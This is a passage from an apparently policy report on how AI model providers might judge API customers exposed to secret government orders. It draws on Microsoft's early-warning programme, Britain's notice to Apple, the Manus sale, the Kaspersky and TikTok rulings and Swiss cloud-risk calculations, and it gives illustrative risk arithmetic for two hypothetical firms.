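It is less clear whether the duty applies if firm A finds the flaw itself, in Singapore, in a client's code. Firm A might avoid the duty by doing no business in China and keeping its findings from its parent. But if the client does business in China, firm A's report may start the client's own 48-hour period, whoever owns firm A. An ownership test, which grants or refuses access according to who controls the customer, would miss this second route, because anyone who receives a finding can become subject to the duty.

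### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has had to make a similar judgement about companies with which it shares secrets. It releases security fixes on a fixed Tuesday each month, and through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) it tells selected security companies about the flaws beforehand so that they can protect their customers. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement. As of August 2025, they included at least a dozen Chinese companies, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*.

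In 2012 Microsoft accused its Chinese partner Hangzhou DPtech of breaking their agreement by disclosing information that exposed a major flaw in Windows. Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports that Microsoft responded that year by suspending a Chinese partner. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server. Hackers used those flaws to break into tens of thousands of organisations, and Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group that it calls Hafnium.

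The third episode concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025, and the attacks began on 7 July. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. Its spokesperson David Cuddy would not discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

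The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, overstates the evidence when it treats Microsoft's later restrictions as apparent confirmation of a leak. The dates fit a leak, which is a natural explanation after two earlier suspicions, but the hackers could also have found the flaw themselves or obtained it elsewhere. Even if a partner did leak it, it is impossible to tell from the dates whether the partner was obeying the 48-hour rule, following a secret order or selling the information.

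Microsoft changed its policy without settling the question. Microsoft's present rules ask applicants to disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties, and confine partners under mandatory-disclosure laws to the lowest tier of the programme. These partners receive general information six hours before the monthly update and no proof-of-concept code. Chinese partners had previously received at least 24 hours' notice. (Cuddy told reporters in August 2025 that the descriptions would arrive together with the repairs, so either Microsoft has relaxed the rule slightly since then or one of the accounts is imprecise.)

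| Tier | Notice before the update | Open to partners with a legal duty to report flaws? | Time a state would gain from an immediate report | Time it would gain from a report at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes | Up to 6 hours | None |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No | Up to 24 hours | None |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No | Up to 5 days | 3 days |
| Validate | By invitation | No | Depends on the work | Depends on the work |

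The last two columns follow from the notice periods. A partner in the lowest tier can fully comply with the 48-hour rule without telling the Chinese government anything before the repair is public. Even a partner that passes the information on at once gives the government only a general description, six hours before the repair is public.

The restriction is easy to defend and apply because it depends on a specific legal duty that anyone can look up. Microsoft does not have to decide whether a partner is honest or guess how often China uses article 14. If another country passed a reporting law like China's, its companies would move to the same tier, and if China repealed its rules, Chinese companies could presumably apply to move up. Microsoft also reduced access without ending it, so the customers of Chinese security companies still get some protection, though later than other companies'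 customers.

A rule of this kind does not account for specific orders. A partner in a country with no reporting law could receive five days' notice even if its government could secretly order it to hand over everything it knew. The wording also leaves firm A's status unclear. One passage of Microsoft's rules restricts partners "located in" countries with mandatory disclosure, which would not include a company in Singapore. Another restricts partners that fall under such laws, which might include that company if it also did business in China. A model provider that copied the rule would have to choose between the two wordings.

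### Britain's notice to Apple

On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to open up its users' encrypted accounts. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act, which also applies to firm B. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files in Apple's iCloud storage so that Apple cannot read them. Computer Weekly describes the demand as extending existing police powers to users of this setting. According to a later court filing, the notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

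Apple resisted by withdrawing the setting from users in Britain and challenging the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, asked the tribunal not to reveal that a hearing would take place on 14 March. iClarified reports that the ministry cited its policy of "neither confirming nor denying" individual notices, and that the tribunal largely sided with Apple on publicity. Apple's first appeal failed, but in August 2026 Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, announced that the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint from Apple against the home secretary's powers.

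Britain wanted access to the encrypted files of users in other countries. Apple did not build that access, but withdrawing the setting was at best a compromise, because British users lost its protection.

Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts that the public learned of the order through a leak. The withdrawal of a well-known feature then made the leak easy to believe. Firm B could receive a similar notice about its own product, but newspapers are unlikely to be watching the firm, and it may have no well-known feature to withdraw. It could make the change in an ordinary software update, and its model provider would have no reason to notice.

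### Beijing and the sale of Manus

Manus is the closest real case to firm A, although the Chinese government demanded that a sale be reversed, not that anyone hand over data. The company makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little human help. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was a Singapore company, but Manus began as a group of businesses registered in Beijing. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, in a deal worth over $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

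In January, China announced an investigation into Meta's purchase of Manus. In March its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people. On 27 April the commission published a short statement that prohibited the purchase and required the parties to cancel it. The English version in The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) contains no reasons.

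Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law, but it did as China asked. From the start of June it barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports. Manus became independent again on 1 September, after Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million, with Tencent again among the investors. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had said it would delete some user data as part of the separation from Meta.

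China made Meta give up Manus within months, although Meta had the money and reasons to resist. China used its rules on foreign investment and had two of Manus's founders within its borders, so it did not need to settle whether its Intelligence Law binds foreign subsidiaries.

The case also shows a limit of ownership tests. If Manus had been an API customer in the spring of 2026, a provider checking its ownership would have found that it belonged to an American company and had no remaining Chinese shareholders. By September its owners included Tencent, and China had ordered the change. A check at the time of sale would have missed this, as would an annual check run in March.

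None of this shows that China could have made Manus hand over its customers' data. Cancelling a sale is a public act that a government can defend as ordinary investment control, since several governments restrict foreign purchases of technology companies. Secretly taking data from customers in other countries would be a more serious step. But the pressure on the founders would have worked as well for obtaining data as for cancelling the sale.

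### Why few known cases do not mean few orders

The known cases overstate how often companies in democracies resist orders, because resistance is one of the main ways an order becomes public. Apple went to court over its notice, and an unnamed American company had earlier done so over a section 702 directive. A company that complies with a notice and obeys the gag rule files no lawsuit and withdraws no feature. Nobody can say how large the overstatement is without knowing about the cases that stayed secret.

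Transparency reports, in which companies or governments publish how many demands for data they have received or made, can also omit secret orders. Apple could not lawfully have listed the British notice in its own report, because the gag rule forbade it to reveal anything about the notice. A zero in such a report can mean either that the company received no orders of that kind or that it is not allowed to mention them.

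Standing duties are not counted for a different reason. A Chinese software company might report 500 flaws to the industry ministry in a year without receiving a demand, so a transparency report that counted only demands would accurately show zero.

China also publishes less about flaws than it once did, although the state's power to collect them has grown. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in the Ministry of State Security's database and concluded that the ministry had probably held back critical flaws so that its hackers could use them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry then wiped the historical data from its website. The database does not identify which member company supplied which flaw, and the industry ministry's newer platform does not publish flaws at all.

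A count of known cases can be badly misleading about how often states issue orders. If one country issues 20 orders a year and half become public, while another issues 1,000 and only one in 500 becomes public, the first will have about ten known cases and the second about two. Ranking them by known cases would wrongly put the first country ahead.

By the same reasoning, the absence of known orders is weak evidence that few exist if orders rarely become public. Imagine a provider that knows of no orders and thinks a state is equally likely to have issued 10 or 1,000. If each order has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, 1,000 is practically ruled out, because the provider would almost certainly have heard of some. If the chance is one in 10,000, the provider would hear of none 99.9% of the time after 10 orders and about 90% of the time after 1,000, so hearing of none favours the smaller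 number by odds of only about 1.1 to 1.

These chances are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, which presumably differ a great deal between countries and between kinds of order within one country. For example, the public is fairly likely to learn of a British notice that forces a famous company to withdraw a feature, but not of a phone call asking a manager in Singapore for one client's file.

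## How courts and regulators have judged companies by the laws over them

Regulators and judges have had to decide what companies subject to secret state orders may sell or do, without knowing how many such orders the state issues. In the cases below, nobody publicly proved that the company had carried out an order of the kind the authorities feared. The cases differ in how much the authorities had to show and in what the company could have done to change the result.

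### Europe's criteria for 5G suppliers

In October 2019 the EU's member states published a joint assessment of the risks to 5G mobile networks. One of the risks was that a government outside the EU might make an equipment supplier help it spy on a network or disrupt it. The assessment listed four factors that make this more likely:

- strong links between the supplier and a government
- the home country's law, especially where there are no democratic checks on the state or no security or data protection agreement with the EU
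- the supplier's ownership
- the state's ability to exert any other form of pressure, including through the place where the supplier makes its equipment

The list has no weights or pass mark, and a supplier can do badly on it without any record of interference. Firm A, the Singapore code-security company with a Chinese majority owner, would do badly on ownership, law and pressure. The last two results would be mostly due to that same owner, so counting all three separately would exaggerate the case against the firm. Firm B, the British software company, is subject to a government with wide powers, but a judicial commissioner has to approve their use.

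In January 2020 the EU member states and the European Commission agreed on the 5G toolbox, which recommends that governments assess each supplier and restrict high-risk ones, if necessary by excluding them from the most sensitive parts of a network. It is not binding, and governments have applied it unevenly. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that would turn much of the toolbox into binding rules on high-risk suppliers. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

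### The American ban on Kaspersky

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. International Trade Insights (2024) calls this the department's first such ban under an executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the reasons.

Kaspersky's American business was a Massachusetts company with a British owner, and servers in Switzerland processed threat data from its North American users. The bureau found ties to Russia that a location test, which looks only at where a company is incorporated or connects from, would have missed. The British company had its headquarters in Moscow, a Russian company held the rights to the software, and the founder and majority owner lived in Russia. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was under Russian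 jurisdiction or had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

Once the legal duty was conceded, the bureau considered what Russia could gain. Antivirus software runs at the core of a computer's operating system, where it can reach every file, and it regularly receives updates from its maker. The bureau argued that Russia could use the software to copy data, install malicious software or withhold updates from chosen customers. It cited the Russian state's own hacking as evidence of Russia's intent, but the public notice describes no occasion on which Kaspersky helped. The bureau also treated the product's quality as irrelevant, since a good virus scanner would be just as useful to a government that controlled it.

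Kaspersky made several offers and arguments in reply:

| What Kaspersky offered or argued | Why the bureau rejected it |
|---|---|
| Changes to its American operations and staff | Employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the systems |
| Staff in Russia see only data that cannot identify a person | Managers can rewrite an internal policy at will, engineers can build a way around it, and the licence terms list data that could identify users |
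| Safeguards stop malicious code from reaching users | Kaspersky need not insert any code, because it could tell hackers which devices run which vulnerable software |

The last of these answers also applies to firm A, whose business is finding flaws that nobody else knows about. The bureau noted that Kaspersky is very well placed to find such flaws because it scans computers around the world.

The bureau found that none of the technical measures offered to protect users' data would be "completely effective". Few security measures at any company would meet that standard. The detailed reasoning is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot check whether the bureau assessed the offers fairly. Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its American business on 20 July 2024 because the business was no longer viable.

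Under the ban, Kaspersky could still sell Americans training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational, presumably because a report does not give the company access to the reader's computer.

### TikTok v. Garland

Kaspersky conceded its duty to obey, and the dispute was about safeguards, whereas TikTok disputed how likely it was to be compelled. A 2024 law made it illegal to distribute or maintain the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its operations there were free of Chinese control. TikTok's American company was based in California, but its ultimate parent, ByteDance, has operations in China. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

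The court assumed that the law affected free speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It accepted keeping the personal data of 170 million American users from China as such an interest. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users see, but the court did not rely on that argument.

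TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what China could do with it. It argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because it had more efficient ways of getting the same information. The court replied that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get the data, the court said, TikTok had given no reason to doubt that the government's fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including Chinese law and China's years of collecting large datasets about Americans. The court did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had filed.

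The court therefore found only that Congress could reasonably believe China might make such a demand, not that China probably would. A judge who put the chance at one in ten could have upheld the law on the same reasoning, so a provider that cites the case as proof that China would compel firm A is overstating what the court found.

TikTok also proposed milder remedies, including limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government in 2021 and 2022. The court held that the government did not have to choose the mildest remedy that might work. According to the government, ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the app's recommendation algorithm.

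Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, examined the alternatives more closely. He thought threatening TikTok's American staff with criminal penalties would do little to deter the Chinese state. He also noted that the software might be too large and complex for anyone to detect a violation. Both points apply to a customer's promise not to share a model's outputs, because the promise does not bind the state and a breach may go undetected. Gorsuch admitted that judging what a foreign adversary will do requires "large elements of prophecy".

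The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. It depended on TikTok's scale, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to Chinese control, and a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

TikTok went offline in the United States after the ruling and returned almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). A year later, its American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. The 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled once owners from an adversary country hold 20%, a much lower threshold than the 50% in Anthropic's rule.

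### The Irish decision on TikTok

Under European data protection law, a company that sends personal data outside Europe must show that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, unless the European Commission has approved the destination country. It has not approved China, so TikTok had the burden of proof in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025). The regulator did not have to show that China had demanded anything or ever would.

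TikTok argued that it kept European users' data on servers in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, and that ByteDance staff in China only accessed it remotely. TikTok conceded in its own legal assessment that several Chinese laws fell short of European standards, noting, for example, that the National Intelligence Law does not clearly define "support, assist and cooperate". But it argued that these laws did not matter, because Chinese authorities may not lawfully compel anyone to hand over data stored in another country.

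TikTok supported this with expert opinions. Ke Xu, a professor of Chinese law, knew of no case in which the authorities had compelled or tried to compel such a disclosure. Clifford Chance, the firm that had reviewed Huawei's legal opinion, had not seen one either.

The regulator replied that the experts had answered the wrong question, because TikTok had asked them only about data on foreign servers. When an engineer in China opens a European user's record, the record is on a computer in China, even if only briefly. Officials could demand it there without seeking data held in another country. Neither the experts' reading of the law nor their experience covered this situation.

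TikTok's security measures did not help it much either. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026) explains that the regulator regarded encryption and similar controls as ways to keep out unauthorized people, which do not stop a state from using an employee who has authorization.

The regulator fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok had told the inquiry throughout that it stored no European data in China, but it then found that some had been stored there and corrected its evidence shortly before the decision, according to a statement by the Data Protection Commission (2025). The regulator did not base its findings on this and opened a separate inquiry. A provider that asks a customer where it keeps its outputs may likewise get a wrong answer even if the customer isn't lying.

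TikTok appealed, and the courts let the transfers continue in the meantime. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the High Court found that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok from a suspension was nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed to leave the ban on hold until the High Court ruled on the appeal.

On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld the finding that the transfers were unlawful. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge held that the regulator only had to find a gap in TikTok's own assessment and did not need to examine Chinese law independently.

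The judge nevertheless cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them, because the regulator had made two mistakes. It had refused to consider a further expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had dismissed TikTok's newer privacy measures, which include replacing identifying details with codes, without explaining why they made no difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reported that TikTok could keep sending data to China while the regulator reconsidered, and that the fine stood, though the court delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June.

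### How much proof is enough

A provider could refuse a customer when the law allows a state to compel that customer, only when there are also other signs of danger, or only when there is evidence that the state has compelled similar companies before.

The Irish decision comes closest to treating legal possibility as enough to rule against a company. The bar was in one respect even lower, because TikTok lost by failing to rule that possibility out. Companies in democracies can fail this standard too. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance law. The standard is workable in data protection because the European Commission can approve whole countries, which now include the United States and Britain.

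The 5G criteria, the Kaspersky ban and the American TikTok ruling all required both a law and ownership or other ties that put the company within the foreign state's reach. In the two American cases, the US government also cited the foreign state's past hacking or data collection and something valuable that the company could give it. Those two cases are therefore relevant to the fifth condition for harm, that what the state obtains is useful, as well as the first.

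None of the authorities required evidence that the state had already compelled the company in question. This is reasonable, because gag rules can keep such demands secret. Gag rules also make it hard to assess what TikTok's experts said. A large law firm in China is more likely than a newspaper to hear about secret demands, so the fact that it hasn't seen one is some evidence. But clients who received one might not have been free to tell the firm.

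Only the Irish courts fully considered the likelihood of compulsion, when they decided whether the ban should apply during the appeal. They compared a limited risk over a few months with a large and certain cost. A provider deciding how much access to give a customer faces a similar choice, and it can also change its decision later. The most sensible standard for that decision seems to be a law that allows compulsion, combined with the customer's ties to the state and something valuable for the state to gain. Law alone excludes too many customers, and a provider that waits for proof that the state compels companies in practice will usually act too late.

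### Whether good conduct can be a defence

Companies that lose these cases can fairly object that good behaviour would not have changed the outcome. The case against Kaspersky would have been just as strong even if it had protected its American users faultlessly for decades. No company can prove that its government will never give it an order, and judging a company by its government's conduct also looks much like guilt by association.

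The usual reply is that the argument is about the state's power over the company, not the company's character. An honest company that must obey the FSB is as useful to the FSB as a dishonest one, perhaps more so, because its customers trust it. On this view, a company can rebut the case only by changing what the state can reach, which it can do by selling the business, cutting off access from the home country or no longer holding the data. The American law explicitly gave TikTok the option of a sale.

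This reply is right about what the evidence means, but it helps companies less than it seems to. To satisfy the American authorities, the owner would have had to come close to giving up the business. A provider can ask a customer to keep outputs away from its parent company, which is less demanding than a sale.

A company's conduct can also be relevant. If a company has fought an order, as Apple fought the British notice, that is some evidence about the third condition, whether the customer complies. TikTok's experts could say only that they knew of no orders, which does not show what the company would do if it received one. TikTok's mistake about where it stored data gave the regulator a reason to doubt its other assurances, although an honest error is not evidence that a company would give in to a state.

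### When the company is a buyer

Kaspersky, TikTok and the 5G manufacturers were all suppliers, and governments feared that a state would use their products to reach the people who had installed them. A customer of a model API is a buyer and installs nothing on the provider's machines, so a state that controlled firm A could not use the account to plant malicious code there or to withhold updates from the provider. The provider also sees every request firm A makes, whereas the American government worried that it could not see what Kaspersky's and TikTok's software was doing.

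Cutting off a buyer can leave more of the risk in place than banning a seller. Under the ban, Kaspersky had to stop sending updates and collecting data in the United States by 29 September 2024, which ended most of what Russia could have gained from its software there. If a provider cuts off firm A, the state can still demand everything firm A has kept. The exemption for Kaspersky's reports doesn't carry over to buyers either, because those reports brought information to Americans, while a model's answers go to the buyer, and the state may want the information in them.

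The Irish case is a better guide here because TikTok's European company was sending information to people under another country's law, as a provider does. Suppose firm A stores the model's findings in Singapore but lets engineers at its parent's Shanghai office open them remotely. On the Irish regulator's reasoning, the findings are in China whenever someone there reads them, and a Chinese order to hand them over would not need legal force in Singapore. A provider should therefore ask where staff of the customer and its parent company can read outputs, as well as where the customer stores them.

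Many buyers are also suppliers. Firms A and B both hold their own customers' material, so those customers could make the same arguments against them that were made against Kaspersky. The customers can look into either firm before they sign a contract. But if firm A finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's other users have no such choice, though they would be at risk if a state learned of it. The provider may be the only party able to take those users into account.

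A provider also has to decide with much less information than these authorities had. The Commerce Department could subpoena documents from Kaspersky, and nearly three years passed between the Justice Department's referral and the ban. A provider usually has to rely on what the customer tells it and what it can find in public records. But it has options between a ban and full access. It could start by giving firm A a weaker model or excluding searches for unknown flaws, then widen access if firm A shows that its parent cannot see the results.

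## Scoring countries and estimating the chance of an order

The authorities that judged Kaspersky and TikTok each spent years examining one company. In July 2020 the EU's highest court gave a similar task to ordinary businesses that send personal data out of Europe. These businesses have since developed procedures, templates and a well-known spreadsheet for judging whether a foreign government might compel the recipient, and a model provider can borrow from these.

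### What exporters had to do after Schrems II

The judgment, called Schrems II after the Austrian campaigner behind the case, struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that more than 5,400 companies used to send data to the United States. McLaughlin notes that the court had now removed the main route for such transfers twice in five years. Both times it found American surveillance law too broad.

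Exporters could still use standard contractual clauses, a model contract issued by the European Commission. But a contract between two companies does not bind a foreign state, so the exporter has to check, with the recipient's help, whether the law in the recipient's country meets the standard of essential equivalence on which TikTok lost in Ireland. If it doesn't, the exporter must add safeguards or stop the transfer, as Eubelius' *Export of personal data outside the European Union* explains.

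The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, issued the final version of its guidance, *Recommendations 01/2020*, in June 2021. A draft guide from the French authority, CNIL (2024), sets out the assessment in six steps:

1. Describe the transfer, including how sensitive the data is.
2. Document the legal tool that permits it, such as the standard clauses.
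3. Evaluate the law and practice of the destination country, and whether the tool still works there.
4. Choose extra safeguards if it does not.
5. Put those safeguards into effect.
6. Repeat the evaluation at suitable intervals.

Thomas Helbing's *EU Standard Contractual Clauses and Transfer Impact Assessment* recommends a review at least every 24 months, and sooner if something specific changes.

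Most of this would work for API customers, but the fourth step is harder. An exporter that uses a foreign company only for storage can encrypt the data and keep the key, so the company has nothing readable to hand over. A model provider can't do the same, because the customer has to be able to read the model's answers.

### Whether probability may count

European regulators have disagreed with exporters, and to some extent with themselves, about the third step. An exporter might find that a foreign law allows access to its data but think it very unlikely that officials would want, for example, a furniture shop's customer list. In January 2021 the regulators rejected this reasoning, according to Newman (2021) in *EU data transfers need legal privacy analysis, not just precedent, regulators say*. They said exporters must rely on legal analysis and not on "practical experience", partly because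 the likelihood of access would be very difficult to assess.

The EDPB's final recommendations were softer. They let an exporter proceed without extra safeguards if it could demonstrate and document that it had "no reason to believe" the problematic law would apply in practice to its data and its recipient. This allows evidence about practice but sets no numerical threshold, so someone who estimates a 2% chance of access over five years could argue either way about whether that is a reason to believe the law would apply.

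Austria's regulator was stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding why the first pieces fell in the transatlantic transfers domino* describes a decision requiring safeguards to "eliminate the possibility" of access by American intelligence agencies. EDPB (2025) summarises a case in which Google asked for a risk-based approach and the Austrian authority replied that European data protection law contains no such principle for transfers. Christakis (2024) attacks this position in *The Zero Risk Fallacy*, arguing that the authorities have in effect been asking exporters to remove every risk of foreign access.

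Caution is not the only reason for the strict view. Exporters want the transfer to go ahead, so they have an incentive to underestimate the chance of an order, and gag rules make it hard to prove them wrong. But a zero-risk standard treats the furniture shop the same as a human rights group, although a foreign intelligence service would certainly distinguish between them.

A model provider deciding whom to supply isn't applying European transfer law, so it may use probabilities if they help. The regulators' practical objection still applies, because secret orders are no easier to predict when the data describes software flaws.

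### Rosenthal's spreadsheet

In 2019 a large Swiss bank asked the lawyer David Rosenthal what safeguards it would need before using an American cloud service. *How to deal with US cloud risks in times of Trump* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes the resulting statistical method, which breaks the risk of foreign access into 19 conditions. Rosenthal published it as a free spreadsheet in 2020, and Swiss banks and public bodies now use it widely. Splitting up the risk lets people argue about one condition at a time and see which safeguard would lower the total most.

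Rosenthal says that with the right safeguards, the estimated chance of access by the United States or a country with a comparable legal system is generally below 1.5% over five years. He calls this value theoretical.

The best-documented use is Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Einsatz von Cloud-Lösungen in der kantonalen Verwaltung (Microsoft 365), Zulassung* (2022), the cantonal government's decision to approve Microsoft's office software. Lawyers and technical staff from the canton's IT office, prosecution service, tax office, chancellery and police settled the estimates in a workshop. The Federal Office of Justice supplied figures on American requests for legal assistance, and its specialists added what they knew about requests that Switzerland had rejected or the Americans had never filed.

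The estimated chance of successful American access over five years was 0.74% for files from the canton's case-management systems and 0.95% for ordinary documents and email. From the first figure, the government also calculated that it would take 1,552 years for the chance of at least one successful access to reach 90%. This calculation adds no evidence, and it assumes that American law and Microsoft's business will stay as they were in 2022 for that whole period.

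Zurich then made the method its standard. A cloud service passes on this point if the 90% mark is more than 100 years away, or roughly an 11% chance over five years. datenrecht, a Swiss data law website, notes that this limit is more than ten times the estimate for Microsoft's software. It adds that if American officials did get the data after a proper assessment, the Swiss officials who had approved the service would arguably not have broken official secrecy intentionally or negligently. The estimate therefore protects the people who make it even if it is wrong, but a model provider needs an accurate one.

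In June 2022, however, the Swiss federal data protection commissioner criticised Suva, a Swiss institution that had used a similar calculation to approve the same Microsoft software. According to Walder Wyss' *Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner questions risk-based approach* (2022), the commissioner doubted that the law allowed the approach. He also found it unclear where the probabilities came from and doubted that they were as accurate as they looked, but he did not forbid Suva to continue.

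The method's wide use does little to answer this. Zurich's decision says the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has adopted the method, but IAPP's *Transfer Impact Assessment Templates* (2021) hosts it alongside another template and states that the association endorses neither.

People can also agree on a method but disagree about its inputs. The legal scholars Markus Schefer and Philip Glass argued that American authorities can freely reach all data in the cloud. In *Eine Replik auf das «Cloud»-Gutachten*, Rosenthal rejected that assumption and the conclusions based on it, though all three accept a risk-based approach. Schefer and Glass would presumably get a very different answer from filling in a spreadsheet than Rosenthal would.

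Political developments then made the inputs less certain. In March 2025, members of Zurich's parliament from six parties questioned the government about its finding that American access was highly unlikely (L'Orange Seigo, Langenegger and colleagues, 2025, *Risiken von Microsoft-365-Cloud*). Two months later, Rosenthal acknowledged that some safeguards work only if American officials obey American law and the courts enforce it. In his revised spreadsheet, users describe four scenarios for how the situation might develop, estimate the chance of access under each, and average the results, weighted by each scenario's likelihood.

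### The same arithmetic for API customers

A provider doesn't need 19 conditions to see what this kind of calculation can do. Three chances are enough:

**p = chance of an order × chance that the customer complies × chance that the provider does not learn in time**

If p is the chance of a harmful order in one year, the chance of no harmful order that year is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of none in n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is **1 − (1 − p)^n**.

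The chance of an order is the chance that a law applies to the customer and that the state uses it, which are the first two conditions for harm. Whether the state gains anything useful is part of severity, which needs a separate estimate.

The figures below for firms A and B are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are not estimates of what China or Britain does.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
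|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order in a year | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the customer complies | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that the provider does not learn in time | 80% | 80% |
| Risk in one year | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Risk over five years | about 17% | about 5.5% |

Each chance is conditional on the earlier ones, so the 80% for firm A should be the chance that the provider stays unaware of an order that firm A has obeyed. An estimate based on customers in general would be too low, because a company that obeys quietly is less likely to warn anyone than one that goes to court.

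The last probability also depends on what the state demands. If it demands the description of an unrepaired flaw, the probability should be close to 100%, which would raise firm A's five-year risk to about 21%. If it demands an API key, which the provider can still revoke, the probability might be 40%, and the five-year risk would be about 9%. A provider would do better to run the calculation separately for each kind of demand.

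The chance of an order is by far the weakest number. Keeping firm A's other two figures fixed and changing only that one gives:

| Chance of an order in a year | Firm A's risk over five years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 2% |
| 1% | about 3.5% |
| 2% | about 7% |
| 5% | about 17% |
| 10% | about 31% |
| 20% | about 54% |

Nothing in the public record rules out either end of this table for a company like firm A. The ranking of the two firms is also uncertain, because firm B becomes the riskier customer if firm A's chance of an order is below about 1.6% a year and firm B's stays at 2%.

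A provider would need about 300 customer-years without a single order to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its customers in a country receive an order each year. Watching 100 customers for three years would be enough. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no orders in that time would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. This assumes the provider would hear of every order. If it heard of only one in ten, it would need about 3,000 customer-years without hearing of one. It would also have to know that proportion, which it cannot reliably estimate from known cases.

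Zurich at least had official figures on legal assistance requests and could ask the people who handled them. A provider with customers exposed to Chinese law has nothing comparable. It can still use the formula to find out which assumptions matter, but it should report a range, such as 2% to 54%, rather than the middle figure of 17%.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula was built for specific orders and gives strange results for a standing duty. If firm A's parent uses the model on its own products in China, the 48-hour reporting rule applies to every flaw it finds, so the chance of a demand is close to 100%. With the other two figures unchanged, the risk is 72% in one year and 99.8% over five, but the five-year figure adds almost no information. It would be more useful to estimate how many flaws the parent will report. If it finds 20 a year and reports nine in ten, the ministry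 receives 18, and the provider can ask how many of those the parent would have found without the model.

A single decree can also affect many customers at once. A provider with 100 customers in one country, each facing a 1% risk of being compelled each year, should expect an average of one case a year. If the state picks companies separately, the chance of ten or more cases in the same year is less than one in a million. If the risk comes from a new law that would apply to everyone, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 customers are compelled, and otherwise none are. Each customer's score is the same either way. China's reporting rules applied in the second way, taking effect on the same day for every company they covered.

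Scoring customers one at a time hides this danger. A provider could approve each of the 100 on good grounds and still end up with far too much of its most sensitive output held by customers that one government could compel. Banks limit their total lending to a single country for a similar reason.

The years are also not independent of each other. A state that has obtained something useful from a company will probably seek more, and a war or trade dispute could raise the chance of an order for several years running. Outsiders may not notice the change. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024), who study American national security letters, point out that secrecy makes it hard to detect abuses or changes in how officials use such powers.

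Rosenthal's scenarios deal with part of this problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that relations stay calm and firm A's chance of an order is 2% a year, and a 20% chance that they collapse and it rises to 20%. The five-year risk is then 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 54%, or about 16%. This is almost the same as the 17% from a steady 5% a year, but it calls for a different response. About two-thirds of the risk now comes from a crisis that the provider would see in the news, whereas a steady 5% would come with no such warning. The provider could therefore supply firm A today, on condition that the firm keeps very little, and be ready to withdraw access if relations worsen.

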